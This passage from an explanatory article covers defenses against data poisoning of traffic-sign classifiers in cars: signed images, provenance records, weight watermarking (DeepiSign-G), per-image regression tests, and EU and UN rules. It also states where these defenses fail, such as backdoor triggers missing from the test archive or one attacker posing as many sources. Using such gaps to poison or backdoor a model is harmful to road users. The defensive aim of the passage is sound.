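A carmaker can also make tampering harder before any filter runs. If the camera or the collection server digitally signs every picture, the developer can verify before training that nobody has changed the file since. Someone with access to storage then can't alter pictures unnoticed, and access logs narrow down who tried. A signature doesn't help if the picture was already poisoned when it arrived, as with an uploaded street video, or if the scene itself was manipulated, as with the billboards.

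Records of origin are useful even then. Once a developer finds one poisoned image, it can remove everything from the same source and retrain. When dividing the data among networks that vote, it could also assign images by source instead of individually. An uploader with a thousand poisoned images would then reach only one of the 50 networks, unless that person could pose as many different sources.

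Similar controls exist for the model itself. *DeepiSign-G* (2024) hides a fragile watermark in a network's weights. In one test, the researchers retrained a watermarked traffic-sign classifier for one pass on data with the "stop" and "80 km/h" labels swapped. Accuracy on clean data stayed similar, but the watermark check detected the change. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a developer would have to watermark the model again after each authorised update, and the new watermark would not show whether the fine-tuning data was clean.

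Tests on held-out scenes can find some targeted errors if the developer looks at results for individual images instead of average accuracy. The developer can run the old and new models on the same large archive of recorded signs and list every sign that only the new model gets wrong. People can inspect a few dozen such signs, and would notice a stop sign that the new model classifies as a speed-limit sign in most of its photographs. The archive has to contain the sign the attacker chose and come from sources the attacker could not influence. The comparison will not reveal a backdoor unless the trigger appears in the archive.

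The law explicitly requires little of this for cars. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but under Article 2 this duty does not apply directly to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law. For these vehicles, the Act only obliges the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes future rules.

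UN Regulation No. 155 applies to cars in the countries that have adopted it, which do not include the United States. A manufacturer must operate a cybersecurity management system and must assess and address the risks to each vehicle type, including those from suppliers. The regulation has no specific rule on training data, so protection against poisoning depends on whether the manufacturer, and the authority that reviews its risk assessment, treat the training pipeline as part of the vehicle's security.
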